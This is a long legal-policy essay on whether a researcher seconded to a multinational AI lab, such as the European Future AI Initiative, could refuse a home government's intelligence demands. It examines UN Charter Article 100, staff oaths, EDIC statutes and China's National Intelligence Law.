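# Home-State Intelligence Laws and the Independence of International Staff: Could a Secondee to a Joint AI Lab Refuse a Government's Demand?

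## What is a joint AI lab, and why might its staff owe two conflicting duties?

A joint AI lab is a laboratory that several states set up and oversee to develop or study advanced AI. Its researchers come from different countries, and some keep a government job at home. These researchers can owe two duties at once. The United Nations and similar bodies make their staff promise to take no instructions from any government, while some governments have laws that oblige citizens or companies to help the intelligence services.

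In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a government institute goes to work at a multinational lab abroad for two years, and the institute holds a post open for the researcher's return. Eight months in, a security officer from home asks for a copy of the lab's newest model, citing a law that requires citizens to help. But the researcher has signed a promise to accept no instructions from outside the lab. Asking the lab's lawyers for advice may not be safe either, because telling anyone about the request could break a secrecy rule at home.

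An international organization is a body that states create, usually by treaty, and that has a legal existence separate from theirs, so it can sign contracts, own property and hire people. An international civil servant is a person who works for such an organization and answers only to it in official work, whatever the person's nationality. On joining, each civil servant formally declares this commitment, often in what is called an oath. The commitment is part of what lawyers call the non-instruction rule, best known from Article 100 of the UN Charter, under which staff must not seek or receive instructions from any outside authority and states must not try to influence them.

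A staff member's home state is their country of nationality. The host state is the country where the organization or lab is located. For a Finnish researcher at a lab in Luxembourg, the home state is Finland and the host state is Luxembourg. If a government institute has lent the researcher to the lab, the home state is usually also the employer, so it can apply pressure through the job as well as the law.

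### Who employs the researcher

Some people who work inside an international body are not its employees. The staff rules of the EU-LAC Foundation, which links the European Union with Latin America and the Caribbean, define staff as people who sign an employment contract with the foundation, and a separate paragraph covers people whom its members appoint or second. Four arrangements are common, and they differ in who pays the person, who can recall them and who decides on their next promotion.

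| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can recall or dismiss | Who promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The organization | The organization | The organization |
| Secondment | Usually the organization | The organization, and the lending employer where the agreement allows | The lending employer, for the career after return |
| Loan | The lending employer, often with a refund from the organization | The lending employer | The lending employer |
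| Unpaid government-provided staff | A government, with no refund | That government | That government |

In a secondment, an employer, an employee and a receiving organization agree that the employee will work for the organization for a fixed time and keep a post to return to. The employee, called a secondee, normally has a contract or letter of appointment from the receiving organization. A person on loan normally has neither, and legally remains employed by the original employer throughout.

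Real arrangements don't always fit the table's categories. The European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2026) offers a 24-month post in Brussels in the Commission's department for digital services. Such experts stay in the service of their national employer, which keeps paying their salary while the Commission adds allowances. The EU calls this secondment, but the pay arrangement looks much more like a loan. The label on an agreement is therefore a poor guide to how free the person is, so the terms have to be read as well.

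Pay is probably the least important difference between a secondee and a direct hire. A secondment lasts two or three years, but the career at home may last another twenty. A researcher who expects to return to a home institute therefore has reason to consider how its director, or the ministry above the director, would view a refusal. A direct hire has no post at home to lose, but may still have parents and a flat there, and a passport to renew.

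### What a government might ask for

The security officer in the example wants the model weights, which are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and the right hardware can run the model without doing the research, repeating the failed attempts or paying for the huge computing power that training a large model requires. Copying the weights takes very little computing power. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

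Weights are only one of the things an intelligence service might want. Four demands cover most of the ground, and they put the researcher in rather different positions:

1. **Copy the weights.** The researcher takes the lab's property out of its control. This would breach almost any employment contract, and it tends to leave traces in access logs.
2. **Report on research progress.** The officer wants to know which methods work, when the next training run starts and what the newest model can do. Some of this will appear in journals anyway, and researchers talk shop with old colleagues all the time, so the point at which conversation becomes disclosure is hard to fix.
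3. **Report on colleagues.** The officer asks who is in debt, who is unhappy, who criticizes the government back home. No file has to leave the building. The harm falls on individuals, and the worst of it may fall on colleagues from the same country.
4. **Answer questions after returning home.** The secondment is over, and the researcher is back at the institute with two years of the lab's work in memory. The lab can hardly discipline somebody who has already left.

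A lab can do much to counter the first demand with technical controls that stop any single person from copying the weights. It can do much less about the other three, because the officer wants information the researcher already knows.

### Four bodies of law

Four bodies of law bear on the researcher's answer. One is the organization's internal law, which consists of its staff rules, the terms of appointment and the oath. In many organizations, an administrative tribunal, a court inside the international system, decides disputes between the organization and its staff over these rules.

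Home-state law includes any duty of compelled assistance, meaning a legal requirement to help an intelligence or security service, backed by a penalty. It also includes secrecy law and the terms of the researcher's job at the institute. Host-state law includes rules on personal data and ordinary criminal law, with its offences of espionage and theft of trade secrets. International law between states covers what the governments owe one another, above all under the treaty that founded the organization and any agreement with the host state.

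The same act can be lawful under one of these bodies of law and unlawful under another. Suppose the researcher refuses the home state's request to copy the weights. The organization's internal law requires that refusal, and host-state law almost certainly does too, since copying them would be a crime in most countries. Under home-state law, however, the refusal may be an offence. The home state may have had no right under international law to make the request, but that is a wrong done to the organization and its other members, and a home-state court would not necessarily excuse the researcher because of it.

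The answers also depend on what is being demanded. Once the researcher is home and the officer only wants to talk, host-state law has lost most of its practical reach, and internal law applies mainly through a promise of confidentiality that continues after the job ends. Home-state law is then at its strongest. Whether a secondee "could lawfully refuse" therefore depends on both what the secondee is refusing and whose law is being applied.

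### The European Future AI Initiative

Until recently this question was largely theoretical. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes it as an open, non-profit research lab. It focuses on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than university groups can provide.

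The first phase has more than €1 billion. Private founding partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years. The participating states plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years (GPUs are the processors on which AI models train and run). That is roughly equivalent to 11,400 GPUs running day and night. Operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

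Piotr Sankowski, who heads Poland's national IDEAS research institute, already sits on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). He is an adviser rather than a secondee, but the new lab needs experienced researchers by mid-2027. It will find many of them in institutes like his, and secondment is the usual way to borrow them.

EFAI's commitment to open science makes the first demand somewhat less serious, because a government doesn't need to pressure a researcher for weights that the lab has published. It would still have reason to ask for unreleased models, research plans and information about colleagues.

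### What the EDIC form means for staff

The founders plan to set EFAI up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or EDIC, and the Commission has promised to fast-track the approval. The EU created this legal form in a December 2022 decision, available on EUR-Lex. An EDIC needs at least three member states, and the Commission establishes it by decision. It has legal personality and has its seat in a member state that contributes to it. An assembly of members makes the decisions and appoints a director, who runs the consortium and represents it in law. Companies and other bodies may join, but the member states must hold a majority of the votes.

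The articles that govern EDICs do not deal with staff. They contain no oath, no non-instruction rule and no functional immunity, which protects staff from legal process for what they say and do in an official capacity. Such immunity is held for the organization's benefit, and the organization can waive it. The decision requires an EDIC's statutes to cover members, tasks, seat, duration, liability, contributions, voting rights, ownership of assets including intellectual property, and tax status, but not staff rules. The law of the seat state applies where EU law leaves a gap, so a researcher at an EDIC would probably be an ordinary employee under, say, French or German labour law, unless the founders arrange something else.

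The decision requires the host state to declare whether it recognizes the EDIC as an "international body" for the purposes of value added tax and excise duty. This recognition does not give the EDIC the status of a UN agency. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1416* (2026) set up a consortium for cybersecurity training in Athens. Greece gave the declaration, and the published extracts of the consortium's statutes provide tax relief on official purchases above €300. Neither the recognition nor the tax relief would help a researcher facing a security officer.

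Other European bodies give their staff more legal protection. The *General Provisions* of Eurofound's founding regulation apply the EU's protocol on privileges and immunities to the agency, which researches living and working conditions, and to its staff. Joint undertakings, which EU states can also use for shared technology projects, may have an express rule for seconded staff. One set of *Statutes of the Joint Undertaking* (2020) allows members to propose secondments and requires the secondees to act "with complete independence" under the executive director. That sentence contains only half of the non-instruction rule, because it binds the secondee but does not include a matching promise by the members not to interfere.

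EFAI's founders could write both halves into its statutes, where, the European Commission explains, the founding states of an EDIC define its governance and other working rules. They could also do this later, because changing this part of the statutes needs no new Commission decision. The consortium submits the amendment, and the Commission has 60 days to object. Immunity is harder to provide, because a national court will want a treaty or a law that binds it, and a clause in a consortium's statutes is unlikely to be enough.

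A further difficulty is that officials from the member states may govern the lab. The Dutch central government's chief information officer chairs the assembly of the Digital Commons EDIC, which works on open-source software for governments. Its two vice-chairs are a German state secretary and the chief information security officer of the Italian prime minister's office, as NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026) reports. This arrangement is sensible for a shared software project, but in a lab with secrets worth taking, a researcher would have to turn for protection to a director who owes the job to an assembly in which the researcher's home state votes.

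Governments can also fund a lab without creating a shared legal structure. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced joint funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the AI developer LawZero (2026). Funding from two states does not make a lab an international organization, and it does not place the lab's researchers under an oath or give them immunity.

No joint US-Chinese AI lab exists, although people have proposed several kinds of joint lab. The laws of both countries still matter to a European lab, because it can hire American and Chinese citizens directly. Even with no lending employer or government behind the appointment, these employees keep whatever duties their home state attaches to citizenship.

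## What do Article 100 and the staff oath require, and of whom?

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter binds both staff and governments. Its first paragraph bars the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from outside the organization, and from any action that might reflect on their position as officials "responsible only to the Organization". In the second, each member state promises to respect the "exclusively international character" of these officials' responsibilities and not to seek to influence how they carry them out. Many later rules on the independence of international staff copy or elaborate the article.

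### The wording of Article 100

The ban on instructions applies to staff "in the performance of their duties", so a government can still tell a UN economist to file a tax return or renew a driving licence. If a joint AI lab had the same rule, it would cover an order to copy the model weights or report on a training run, since both concern the lab's work. It is less clear whether the ban would cover an order to inform on colleagues while off duty. But the article's next sentence, which bars actions that might reflect on staff members' position as officials responsible only to the organization, is not limited to the performance of duties, and someone who reports on colleagues to a security service, even off duty, is hardly responsible only to the organization.

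The phrase also limits when the rule applies. A researcher who has gone home no longer performs duties for the organization, so Article 100 offers very little protection against questions asked after the secondment ends.

Staff may not "seek or receive" instructions. An official who calls the embassy to ask which line to take is seeking them. "Receive" is harder to apply, because an official can't stop a government from calling. The ban also covers only instructions, such as an order to copy a file. A security officer who asks how the work is going hasn't given one, so confidentiality rules have to deal with that kind of approach.

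Staff may not take instructions from any government or "any other authority external to the Organization". This covers the home state, the host state, governments that don't belong to the organization, and non-governmental authorities such as political parties. For a secondee, it also covers the institute holding a post open at home. Member states acting together are not external, because they make up the organization. A government that dislikes how the staff are working can say so in the assembly and call for a vote, but it may not privately give orders to its own citizens on the staff.

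In the second paragraph of Article 100, each member state promises "not to seek to influence" the staff, so a state breaks the promise by trying, even if the staff member refuses. Article 100 sets no penalty for breaking this promise. The organization can dismiss an official who takes orders from a government, but it can do little more than protest to the government itself. Whether a citizen could rely on the promise in a court at home depends partly on how that country ranks treaties against its own statutes.

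### The oath and the Staff Regulations

The UN oath is a written declaration. Under the United Nations' *Staff Regulations and Staff Rules, including provisional Staff Rules* (2023), each new staff member promises to work with loyalty, discretion and conscience, to act with only the UN's interests in view, and not to seek or accept instructions about the job from any government or other outside source. They also promise to respect the Staff Regulations and Rules, so breaching those also breaches the oath. The signed declaration is kept in the staff member's file. Anyone who returns after a break of more than three months normally has to sign a new one, according to a bulletin on the duties of staff (United Nations, 2016).

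Regulation 1.2(d) repeats the ban on instructions, but regulation 1.2(i) probably matters more for a researcher. It forbids staff to give any government or other outsider unpublished information they know through their position, unless this is a normal part of the job or the Secretary-General has authorized it. The duty continues after they leave and applies even if nobody has ordered them to disclose anything, so they can breach it in a friendly chat with an old colleague from the ministry or in an interview back at the institute a year later.

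Under the regulations, immunity does not excuse staff from obeying the laws of "the State in which they are located". A Finnish researcher in Luxembourg must therefore obey Luxembourg's laws, but the regulation does not require them to obey every statute that Finland applies to its citizens abroad. If the researcher goes home on holiday, Finland becomes the state in which they are located, and the regulation then requires them to obey Finnish law. An official who works in their own country must obey its laws all year.

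These regulations apply only to people who hold a letter of appointment, so they don't cover most people on loan. The UN fills part of this gap with its *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), which require a similar declaration from experts on mission, who carry out work for the UN without joining its staff. A lab with many researchers on loan would need a similar rule.

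### Is it a breach merely to receive a demand?

The neighbouring texts suggest a narrower meaning for "receive" in Article 100 than the literal one. In the oath, staff promise not to "accept" instructions, and accepting requires a decision. Read literally, "receive" would put an official in breach simply because an outsider had emailed them instructions.

The *Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service* (2013) also imply that receiving a government's instructions is not in itself misconduct. The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which oversees employment conditions across the UN system, writes this code for staff. The 2013 version recognizes that staff who run projects in a country "might receive instructions from the host country". It says they should keep their independence and must consult a supervisor if they think the instructions threaten it. The current version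 keeps this passage almost word for word.

UN practice also supports the narrower reading. In the early 1950s, when the United States was investigating the loyalty of Americans on the UN staff, the Secretary-General held that dismissing someone on a government's mere suspicion would amount to receiving instructions. Hammarskjöld (1961) gave this account in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* while he was the UN's second Secretary-General. On that view, a Secretary-General could read a government's accusation without breaching Article 100, but could not dismiss someone on the accusation alone.

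In a disciplinary case from the 1980s, described in the United Nations' record of practice under Article 100, an official gave colleagues an unofficial draft of a government's proposal without permission and without saying where it came from. The Secretary-General issued a written censure, the mildest sanction available, because the official had become a channel for unauthorized communication between a delegation and the Secretariat. The UN Administrative Tribunal upheld the censure in Judgement No. 377. The offence was circulating the draft, and the tribunal did not need to find that the government had ordered the official to do so.

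A researcher who takes a call from a security officer has therefore probably done nothing wrong, but acting on the demand would be a breach. Whether keeping quiet about it would also be a breach is unclear. The passage on consulting supervisors concerns host-country instructions, and the general duty to report in the Standards concerns breaches of the organization's own rules, so neither plainly covers an approach from the home state that the staff member has turned down. A lab could require staff to report such approaches by adding one sentence to its staff rules. But if home-state law forbids any mention of the request, the researcher would have to break either that law or the staff rule.

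### How the Standards of Conduct treat secondees

The ICSC set up a working group in 2022 to revise the 2013 Standards and adopted a new text in 2025, according to the International Training Centre of the ILO's *Human Resources questions* (2025). The UN General Assembly approved it in a resolution of 30 December 2025, effective 1 January 2026, as Garwe (2026) told members of the staff federation FICSA in *Resolution from the UN General Assembly on the Common System*. The new text, ICSC's *Standards of conduct for the international civil service*, differs from the 2013 version on several points that matter to a secondee.

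| Subject | 2013 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Staff "should not seek nor should they accept" them | Staff "shall neither seek nor receive" them |
| Appearances | Conduct must reflect independence | Staff must also consider how others may perceive their conduct |
| Secondees | The rule applies equally to them | Unchanged |
| Staff careers | Governments will not intervene when staff lobby them about their own status | Governments will also not lobby for particular candidates or staff |
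| Staff looking for a government job | Nothing on governments | Governments will refrain from undue influence on their official decisions |

The 2026 wording is firmer and returns to the Charter's verb "receive". The passage on secondees is the same in both versions. Under it, staff are in no sense representatives of a government, and this "applies equally to those on secondment from Governments" and to people whose services someone else has made available, a group that seems to include people on loan.

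The new sentence about staff seeking a government job is useful to secondees, because nearly all of them expect to work for their government again. But the protection is weak, since it forbids only "undue" influence and describes what governments are understood to have promised under Article 100 rather than adding a new obligation.

Under both versions, staff also should not take extra payments from a government in connection with their assignment, whether before, during or after it, and governments should not offer them. A national institute that tops up a secondee's salary would go against this standard. The European Commission's seconded national experts could not work under it, because their employers at home continue to pay them.

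The International Civil Service Advisory Board's *Report on Standards of Conduct in the International Civil Service* (1954), the original version of the code, also treats secondees as international officials for as long as they serve. But it warns that this "will not be easy of attainment" unless the national service assures them that it expects them to act as international officials, and backs the assurance with practical steps such as protecting their promotion, pension or seniority. The 2013 and 2026 texts dropped this condition, so they require secondees to be independent but don't require the lending employer to provide such assurance or support.

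The Standards are a guide to conduct, and their legal force depends on each organization's own rules. For example, the governing board of the ILO's training centre in Turin had to consider the 2026 text before the centre could incorporate it into its regulations. The Standards would not apply to a new lab outside the UN system unless its founders adopted them.

### What the rule leaves alone

International civil servants keep their nationality and their vote, and under the Standards they need not give up "personal political views or national perspectives". They may generally belong to a political party if its prevailing views and the obligations it places on members are consistent with the oath. They have less freedom to speak in public. During the 2026 race for Secretary-General, the UN reminded staff in a circular that saying they were writing in a personal capacity did not release them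 from their duties, Inter Press Service reported.

Staff also keep their ordinary civic duties. The Advisory Board's 1954 report gives the examples of helping the courts, respecting their judgments and answering a legal summons, as long as the matter is unrelated to the organization's work or interests. When in doubt, a staff member should ask the head of the organization. If the head decides that a government's request is incompatible with the organization's interests, that decision is final for the staff member. Under this approach, a staff member would still have to pay taxes but would not be bound by a government's demand for model weights.

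It also gives the researcher someone to refer the officer to, which is probably easier than refusing alone. But the home state may not accept that the director of a foreign lab can decide what its citizens owe it. The 2013 and 2026 Standards have no comparable passage on the duties of citizenship.

Military service is a national duty that does compete with a UN job, and a 1987 case shows how the UN handled it. A member state wanted to conscript one of its nationals who worked for the UN's regional commission for Western Asia. The general convention on UN immunities exempts officials from national service, but the commission's agreement with its host state made an exception for that state's own nationals. The UN's Legal Counsel found no legal ground to object. If conscripted, a staff member who did not resign would either leave the UN's service or go on special leave without pay, depending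 on the contract, and so would not work for the UN and the state at the same time. An intelligence service, by contrast, usually wants its source to stay in the job.

Staff may also have authorized contact with governments. Under rule 1.1(b), the oath does not prevent staff from working closely with a government where that government and the UN have an agreement. The head of an organization may also ask a staff member to act as a liaison with their home government. According to the 1954 report, the liaison should take up questions with the government on behalf of the head, and never with the head on behalf of the government. A lab's staff could therefore brief ministries and answer technical questions if the lab had decided what they could discuss.

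### Balfour, Khrushchev and the neutral official

The rule began as a reaction against the first plan for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Under that plan, nine national secretaries, each with a staff from home, would have taken turns as secretary to the League's council under the Secretary-General's supervision. Sir Eric Drummond, the first Secretary-General, built a single international staff instead. In May 1920 Arthur Balfour, the British member of the council, set out the principle in a report, which said that once appointed, staff were for the time being the servants only of the League and their duties were "not national but international".

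The League's Staff Regulations of 1922 turned this into a ban on seeking or receiving outside instructions, but the ban bound only the staff. As Tavadian (2024) points out in *The international civil service*, no League legal text obliged member states to protect officials' independence. Member states first promised not to try to influence the staff in 1945, in Article 100. Hammarskjöld attributed the article's two-sided wording partly to the pressure that Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany had put on their nationals in the League secretariat.

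The commission that prepared the UN's first session concluded that secondees, who were on temporary release from national administrations and "dependent upon them for their future", could not fully put the international interest first.

By 1961 the idea of an independent international staff was under attack. The Soviet Union accused Hammarskjöld of bias in the UN's operation in the Congo, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed replacing the Secretary-General with a committee of three, one from each political bloc. The American columnist Walter Lippmann reported Khrushchev as saying that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men".

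The argument is serious, though Khrushchev had an obvious interest in making it. League officials could claim to be neutral because they mostly prepared papers and left the political choices to governments. The Charter, by contrast, allows UN bodies to give the Secretary-General political tasks. In the Congo, the Security Council told Hammarskjöld to help a central government that then split into rival camps, each with foreign supporters, and almost anything the UN did next was bound to favour one of them. An official in that position has to use judgement, and everyone's upbringing and convictions influence their judgement.

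Hammarskjöld conceded much of this in his reply, a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961. He said that international officials have sympathies and ideals like anyone else, but that the job requires them to know their own reactions and keep those reactions out of their decisions, as judges do. Two weeks later he told the press more bluntly that there is no neutral man, but that a person of integrity can take neutral action.

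This answers the charge of bias well but is a weaker answer to pressure, as the comparison with judges shows. In many countries judges have secure posts and salaries, and they don't go back to work for one of the parties when the trial ends. Hammarskjöld, the rule's best-known defender, recognized this problem and did not rely on the oath alone. He described a secondee's position as psychologically and even politically different from that of a career official, and he expected serious strain if short-term officials made up more than about a third of the staff. He also thought secondees should stay off assignments where their nationality might embarrass them.

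An AI researcher has an easier task in one respect than a Secretary-General had in the Congo, because refusing to copy a file takes no political judgement. A researcher can be a convinced patriot and still refuse, since the non-instruction rule governs what staff do, not their feelings.

### Why a new lab would need its own clause

Article 100 covers only the UN's own staff, and only UN members make the promise in its second paragraph. Other organizations have had to write their own versions. The four below all contain both a duty on the staff and a promise by the members.

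| Founding text | What the organization does | How the clause compares with Article 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Article VII | Promotes and inspects civil nuclear activity | Also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII | Sets up the body that verifies the ban on chemical weapons | Names inspectors expressly alongside other staff |
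| CERN Convention, Article VI | Sets up the European particle physics laboratory | Very close to Article 100, in the founding treaty of a research lab |
| Interpol's constitution, Article 30 | Supports cooperation between national police forces | Staff may not "solicit" or "accept" instructions, so the puzzle over "receive" does not arise |

The IAEA's clause is perhaps the best starting point for an AI lab, because the agency's staff also handle secrets that governments and companies want. CERN is the closest match as an institution, but its clause protects only the Director-General and the staff. Thousands of the scientists who work there are visitors employed by universities and institutes elsewhere. An AI lab that copied CERN's wording and relied heavily on visiting researchers would leave many of them unprotected.

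A lab needs its own clause on staff independence, because a researcher under pressure needs a text to point to. Tavadian compared the staff rules and codes of conduct of 35 organizations and found that all of them accept the independence of staff, although they interpret it differently. Tavadian argues that independence could reasonably count as a general principle of law, which would apply even where a founding treaty does not mention it, but calls the point unsettled. Such a principle would concern organizations that states create by treaty, and it probably would not cover a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, the form that EFAI's founders have chosen.

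Even a well-drafted clause binds only the governments that agree to it, and neither China nor the United States is among EFAI's founders. If the lab's statutes copied Article 100 in full, its Chinese and American employees would have a duty not to take instructions, but their governments would have made no promise to the lab.

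## What does China's National Intelligence Law require of a Chinese citizen abroad?

China's National Intelligence Law requires every Chinese citizen to help the state's intelligence work. It makes no exception for people who live abroad or have taken an international organization's oath. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty goes. The stated penalty for obstruction is fairly light, at up to 15 days' detention unless the conduct is also a crime. A Chinese researcher at a joint AI lab would probably worry more about other things the government controls at home, such as the researcher's next job, permission to leave the country again and the treatment of relatives.

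China's legislature passed the law on 27 June 2017 and made a minor amendment in April 2018, as part of a decision that changed six laws. The original is available in an English machine translation, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). The amended Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), adds the veterans' affairs and healthcare security departments to the offices that help resettle people who have worked with the intelligence services. The Japanese trade agency's translation, JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), is dated 12 March 2026 and still follows the 2018 text. The government does not appear to have published any implementing rules.

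### What the law provides

The services in question are the intelligence arms of the state security agencies, the police and the military.

| Articles | Content |
|---|---|
| 7 | All organizations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with law, and keep its secrets. The state protects those who help. |
| 8 and 19 | The services must respect human rights and lawful interests. They may not exceed their powers or leak trade secrets or personal information. |
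| 10 | The services lawfully use the necessary methods to work inside and outside China. |
| 11 | The services must collect information on acts that endanger China's security and interests, where foreigners commit, direct or fund the acts or collude in them. |
| 14 | The services may ask or require organizations and citizens to give necessary help. |
| 16 | Officers with approval and identification may question people and examine or take files. |
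| 9 and 23–25 | The state rewards major contributions, protects helpers and close relatives who are in danger, resettles helpers who need it and compensates their losses. |
| 27 | Anyone may report abuses by the services, and nobody may retaliate. |
| 28 | People who obstruct lawful intelligence work face workplace discipline, or a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the act is a crime. |
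| 29 | People who leak state secrets about intelligence work face the same penalties. |

Translators disagree about how forceful Article 14 is. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "ask" or "require". *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, uses "request", while Du and Yu (2020), who run a website on Chinese law, use "may require". The choice matters less than it seems, because Article 7 already obliges citizens to help.

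Under Article 28, the intelligence services can recommend that a person's "relevant unit" discipline them. For a secondee, that unit is most likely the home institute holding their post open. The English machine translation renders this discipline as dismissal, which is harsher than the Chinese.

Secrecy may be the more dangerous part of the law for a researcher who wants to refuse. Under China's Criminal Law, giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization normally carries five to ten years in prison. A researcher who turned down an officer and said nothing might face 15 days' detention, while one who told the lab's lawyers about the approach could in theory face years in prison, depending on whether the request was itself a state secret. LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters with a vital bearing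 on national security that officials have identified through legal procedures, and a researcher could hardly check whether officials had done so.

The law's promises to helpers also offer less protection than they appear to. The Canadian analysis found no public example of a Chinese service helping an agent evade prosecution, either by getting the person out of the country or by giving practical advice. A researcher who copied the model weights could therefore face the host state's courts without China's help, although the analysis suggests that Articles 23 to 25 may point to better treatment in future.

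### Defence, offence or nothing new?

Three weeks after the law was adopted, Tanner (2017) argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that it moved citizens' duties from intelligence "defense" to "offense". The 2014 Counter-Espionage Law had mainly obliged people to prevent and stop spying against China, while the new law obliged them to help China's own services gather intelligence. The new law does not define intelligence, and Article 2 ties intelligence work to a concept of national security that includes economic and technological matters. On this reading, the weights of an advanced AI model are an obvious target.

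Gu Bin, a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued the opposite in the Financial Times. He accepted that Article 7 obliges citizens to help but wrote that "national intelligence work must be defensive in nature" (quoted in The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law*, 2019). The best support for this is Article 11, the only article that describes what the services must collect, which covers only acts that endanger China. On this reading, an officer could ask a researcher about a foreign plot against China but could not ask for a lab's newest model.

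Gu's defensive reading is hard to reconcile with Article 2, under which intelligence work also informs major state decisions and helps protect sustainable economic and social development. Article 11 does not forbid the services from collecting information beyond what it lists. Even a purely defensive law would leave a researcher exposed to an officer's demand to report on colleagues, because a service that regards a Chinese colleague's criticism of the government as a threat could call the request defensive. The Diplomat compares the duty to report on others to the Cultural Revolution, when neighbours, workmates and relatives informed on one another.

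Jeremy Daum, of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, takes a third position, that the text adds little to what the state could already do. Several other observers agree at least that the practice predates the law. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) called the law partly "a catch-up move" that consolidates practices and structures other countries built decades ago. Schneier, in *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance*, quotes a former technology executive who recalled that when Huawei was still a small startup, state security officers announced they were sending people to work in the executive's firm, which was to treat them "like regular employees".

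Tanner's reading of the wording is more convincing than Gu's. But Daum's point probably matters more to a researcher, because if the state's power never depended on Article 7, a clever reading of the article will not protect anyone from that power.

### Does "in accordance with law" limit the duty?

The phrase "in accordance with law" (*yifa*) qualifies the citizen's duty in Article 7 and the intelligence services' powers in Articles 10 and 14. Some English versions omit it from Article 10, which makes the services look freer than they are on paper. The phrase could mean that citizens owe only the help that some other law specifies, or that they owe help only while the services act lawfully. It could also mean little more than "as this law provides".

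The fullest public argument on this point concerned Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In May 2018 Huawei gave the US telecoms regulator a 37-page opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019) presents the opinion's main claims alongside other lawyers' replies. Zhong Lun argued that no law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor (a hidden way into a network), that agents cannot compel a company to act against its legitimate interests, and that the intelligence law does not compel "malicious activities". A researcher could similarly argue that help "in accordance with law" cannot include theft, because the law never mentions taking an employer's property and Articles 8 and 19 protect the lawful interests of organizations as well as people.

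Lester Ross, a lawyer in Beijing, called the claim about backdoors "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. Wang Congwei, of another Beijing firm, said the company could not refuse a request for data stored in China. In *The Zhong Lun Declaration*, Clarke (2019), a law professor at George Washington University, also found the opinion unconvincing. According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, Clarke concluded that China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor. Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, largely supported Huawei's position.

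Huawei also cited a review by the London firm Clifford Chance, which found Zhong Lun's analysis sound. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* points out that the review carried a disclaimer saying it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. These facts make the opinion seem less independent, but they don't show that it misreads the law. Its main weakness is that Zhong Lun could point to no published case of anyone enforcing a legal limit on the intelligence services, and such a limit is useful only if somebody other than the services can enforce it.

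Copying the weights may be a crime in Luxembourg, but nothing in Article 7 suggests that "law" includes Luxembourg's. In March 2019 the vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, said that China asks its companies "to strictly abide by local laws" abroad. Zhang was defending Chinese companies rather than interpreting the duties of individuals, and the remark has no legal force. A researcher could still usefully quote it to an officer.

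### Is declining the same as obstructing?

Article 7 creates a duty to help, but the law has no penalty for simply failing to help. Article 28 punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work. Tanner noted that the law neither defines obstruction nor distinguishes it from a failure to support, assist or cooperate.

The National Intelligence Law does not penalize refusal, and the researcher could argue from the 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law that legislators left the penalty out deliberately. In the official English version, China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), separate articles penalize telecoms and delivery companies that withhold assistance, anyone who refuses state security access to relevant data, and anyone who knows of another person's espionage crimes but refuses to provide evidence. The last offence can bring ten days' detention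 and a fine of 30,000 yuan. Intentional obstruction is a separate item in the same list.

However, Hoffman and Kania (2018), in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, quote an older provision on citizens who must by law provide state security agencies with facilities or other assistance for counter-espionage work. Under that provision, refusal "constitutes an intention to obstruct". It comes from the 2017 implementing rules for the Counter-Espionage Law, so it does not directly govern requests under the intelligence law. But the same agencies use both laws, and an officer could easily present a request about a foreign lab as counter-espionage.

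Whether a refusal counts as obstruction may also depend on how the researcher refuses. It is hard to call "I don't have access to that" obstruction, particularly if it is true. It is much easier if the researcher deletes files after a request or warns a colleague whom the officer is investigating. Tanner adds that nothing in the law expressly allows a person to decline to answer questions, and that Chinese criminal procedure gives suspects no right to silence. It is unclear whether that procedure applies to intelligence interviews.

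### Does the duty follow citizens abroad?

Article 7 applies to "any" citizen and does not mention location, while Article 10 allows the intelligence services to work outside China. Zhong Lun argued that the law's territorial jurisdiction does not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside the country. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national knowledge centre on China, Carlsson (2025) interprets the law as applying to citizens wherever they live. For individuals, this is the more natural reading, because international law generally lets a state impose duties on its nationals abroad, and China would have little reason to let its services work overseas if they could not ask anyone there for help.

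Even if the law imposes a duty on a researcher in Luxembourg, Chinese police cannot lawfully detain them there. The 15 days' detention in Article 28 becomes a real prospect only when the researcher travels home, which a secondee is already scheduled to do.

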